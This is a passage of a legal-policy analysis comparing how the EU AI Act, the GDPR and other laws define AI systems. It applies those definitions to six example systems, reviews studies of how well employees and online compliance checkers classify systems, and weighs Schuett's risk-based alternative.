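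### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves everything else as it was in the main table.

| Change | Results that flip |
|---|---|
| A caseworker properly checks every benefits claim | GDPR: covered → not covered |
| An employee properly checks every refund decision | GDPR: arguable → not covered |
| The music app freezes its recommender | None |
| The employer drops the recruiter's review, and the ranker rejects applicants by itself | GDPR: arguable → covered |
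| The hospital sends patients home if the classifier finds nothing, without a doctor looking | GDPR: not covered → covered |
| The council adds a fraud score learned from past claims | AI Act: not covered → covered; section 238(g) and Texas: arguable → covered |

Adding or removing a person changes the result only in the GDPR column. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" includes agents that need confirmation for every action as well as those that need none. Under section 238(g), a refund agent that needs an employee's approval no longer works without significant oversight, but it still qualifies as an intelligent software agent. The hypothetical ISO law might exclude the agent if a court read "without external [...] oversight" literally.

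Freezing the recommender removes one way of meeting section 238(g), but its use of machine learning is enough for another limb.

The fraud score changes the most results because part of the council's program now comes from data. This assumes the score is more than a simple average, which the Commission might exclude. The council could try to reverse the change by having staff study the model, find that it marks down claims from certain streets, and enter that as a fixed rule. The program would then follow only rules that people wrote, although one of them came from the data. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* that companies could exploit the exclusion of rule-based systems in this way. To detect this, an authority would need to know where the rules came from, which the code alone may not reveal.

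### Covered systems that owe little or nothing

A system that meets the AI Act's definition may still have almost no duties attached to it.

| System | Main consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Benefits calculator | None, although assessing eligibility for public benefits is a listed high-risk use |
| Credit score | High-risk duties from December 2027, if it is an AI system |
| CV ranker | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
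| Image classifier | High-risk duties from August 2028, if medical-device law requires an independent assessment |
| Recommender | Only the general duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| Refund agent | AI literacy, and disclosure if it deals with customers directly |

The same technique can lead to different duties. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission does not treat a system as high-risk if it assesses only companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets and other business data. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) cites a tool that organises information in CVs for recruiters' searches as an example of an exempt system, unlike the CV ranker.

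A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk duties just by banning use for hiring in its terms. If its advertisements show recruiters ranking candidates, the European Commission would still treat hiring as an intended purpose.

The 2026 amendments allow the EU to limit the AI Act's requirements for the image classifier where product law already contains equivalent rules on AI. Villalobos-Quesada observes that the definition would still matter, because product laws may take over some of the Act's duties for AI systems.

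The benefits calculator owes nothing under the AI Act, but the council must still follow the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

### How practitioners classify their own systems

Companies usually have to make these judgements themselves. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested how well employees could make them using a web tool that turns the AI Act into a series of questions. All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. Researchers watched 11 of them classify real projects, such as a system that detects fights on trains. The other 67 worked alone and then completed a questionnaire. As they worked, the tool recorded how long they took and which help pages they opened.

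The participants the researchers watched often found it hard to tell whether their project met the definition of an AI system. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether other EU product laws apply and require an independent assessment.

The study cannot show how many people misjudged autonomy because it combined three criteria in one yes-or-no question. The question was whether the system generates outputs from input data, "makes decisions with some autonomy" and infers its responses instead of following only fixed rules. Someone who answered "no" could have meant any of the three. The question is also narrower than the Act, which covers recommendations as well as decisions. An employee considering a CV-ranking system might answer "no" because a recruiter makes the decision, and wrongly conclude that the Act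 does not apply.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications but give no error rate for autonomy or overall. When answering the tool's questions about banned practices, some participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Others were unsure and continued with an answer that might have been wrong. In a follow-up survey of the observed group, only half agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help.

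These results probably understate the difficulty of the definition, because people brought projects they already regarded as AI. A council employee with a benefits calculator would have tested the definition's boundary better. On the other hand, the Commission's guidelines might have helped some participants, but the Commission published them in February 2025, after the researchers had finished collecting data.

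Public compliance checkers have a related weakness. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined twelve checkers and ran six scenarios, including CV screening, through the eight that use questionnaires. The 48 resulting reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often failed to establish what kind of object the user was assessing or what role the user had. A user could receive a plausible "high-risk" label without learning why the Act applied. One of the checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so such gaps could mislead many people.

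A better questionnaire would ask separately where the system's rules came from, whether it produces outputs by itself, and what a person does with those outputs. The answer about the rules would settle most doubtful cases under the AI Act, and the answer about the person's role would matter mainly for the GDPR.

### Defining scope by risk instead of "AI"

Schuett's proposal to define scope by risky uses, techniques and capabilities would avoid many of these problems. Schuett thinks each criterion has gaps if used alone, and so recommends combining them. For example, a law might cover facial recognition that is based on supervised learning and used for law enforcement.

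The table applies this approach to the six systems, assuming that the listed risky uses are public benefits, credit, hiring and medical diagnosis.

| System | Risky use alone | Risky use and supervised learning | Risky use and decisions without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Credit score | Covered | Covered | Arguable, since lenders make the final decision |
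| CV ranker | Covered | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter's review is genuine |
| Image classifier | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Recommender | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Refund agent | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Naming the technique settles the dispute over the credit score and is more precise than using "infers". Schuett defines supervised learning as learning to map inputs to outputs from labelled examples, and past loans with known outcomes are labelled examples.

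Each added condition can only remove systems from the law's scope, so it reduces over-inclusion but can make under-inclusion worse. Requiring supervised learning excludes the benefits calculator, and requiring decisions without human involvement excludes the CV ranker. Schuett also suggests that a recruiting system based on a simple statistical approach poses different risks from one based on supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical approach and a form of supervised learning, and Poretschkin's two scorecards show that a simpler method can treat people in almost the same way as a more complex one.

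Supporters of the AI Act can argue that a broad definition with risk tiers has much the same effect, because the main duties depend mostly on how a system is used. Schuett accepted much of this when discussing the 2021 proposal, and called its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the annexed lists of techniques and uses largely determined what would be regulated. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) similarly defends the breadth of the final definition because it covers many kinds of tool, while each system's risk category determines the obligations.

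The law firm Linklaters makes a practical version of this reply in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*. It calls the definition opaque but describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", because the heavy duties apply to only a few uses. The firm argues that the technology in those uses will often clearly be AI, and that for other uses it makes little practical difference whether a system meets the definition.

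This reply works for four of the six systems. The CV ranker, the image classifier and the recommender are all clearly AI. The main duties apply to the first two, and almost none apply to the recommender. The Act handles the refund agent better than Schuett's approach does, because the disclosure duty applies even though nobody has listed refunds as a risky use.

The reply fails when simple software has a serious use. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so the disputed word "infers" in its definition now decides whether any duties apply to the credit score. None apply to the benefits calculator, even if a mistake in one rule causes it to wrongly refuse thousands of claims. Meinel and colleagues similarly cite COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, as technically simple software that can produce high-risk outcomes. They propose "limited controllability" as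 a better sign of AI than technical complexity. That might settle some borderline cases, but it would probably still exclude the calculator, because staff can read and change every rule.

Lawmakers could keep the AI Act's tiers and close this gap by applying some high-risk duties to any software used for a listed purpose. Testing, logging and human oversight make sense for the benefits calculator, but duties on training data do not. Such a law could also cover a personnel office's spreadsheets, so it would need to exempt software that has no material influence on decisions about people.
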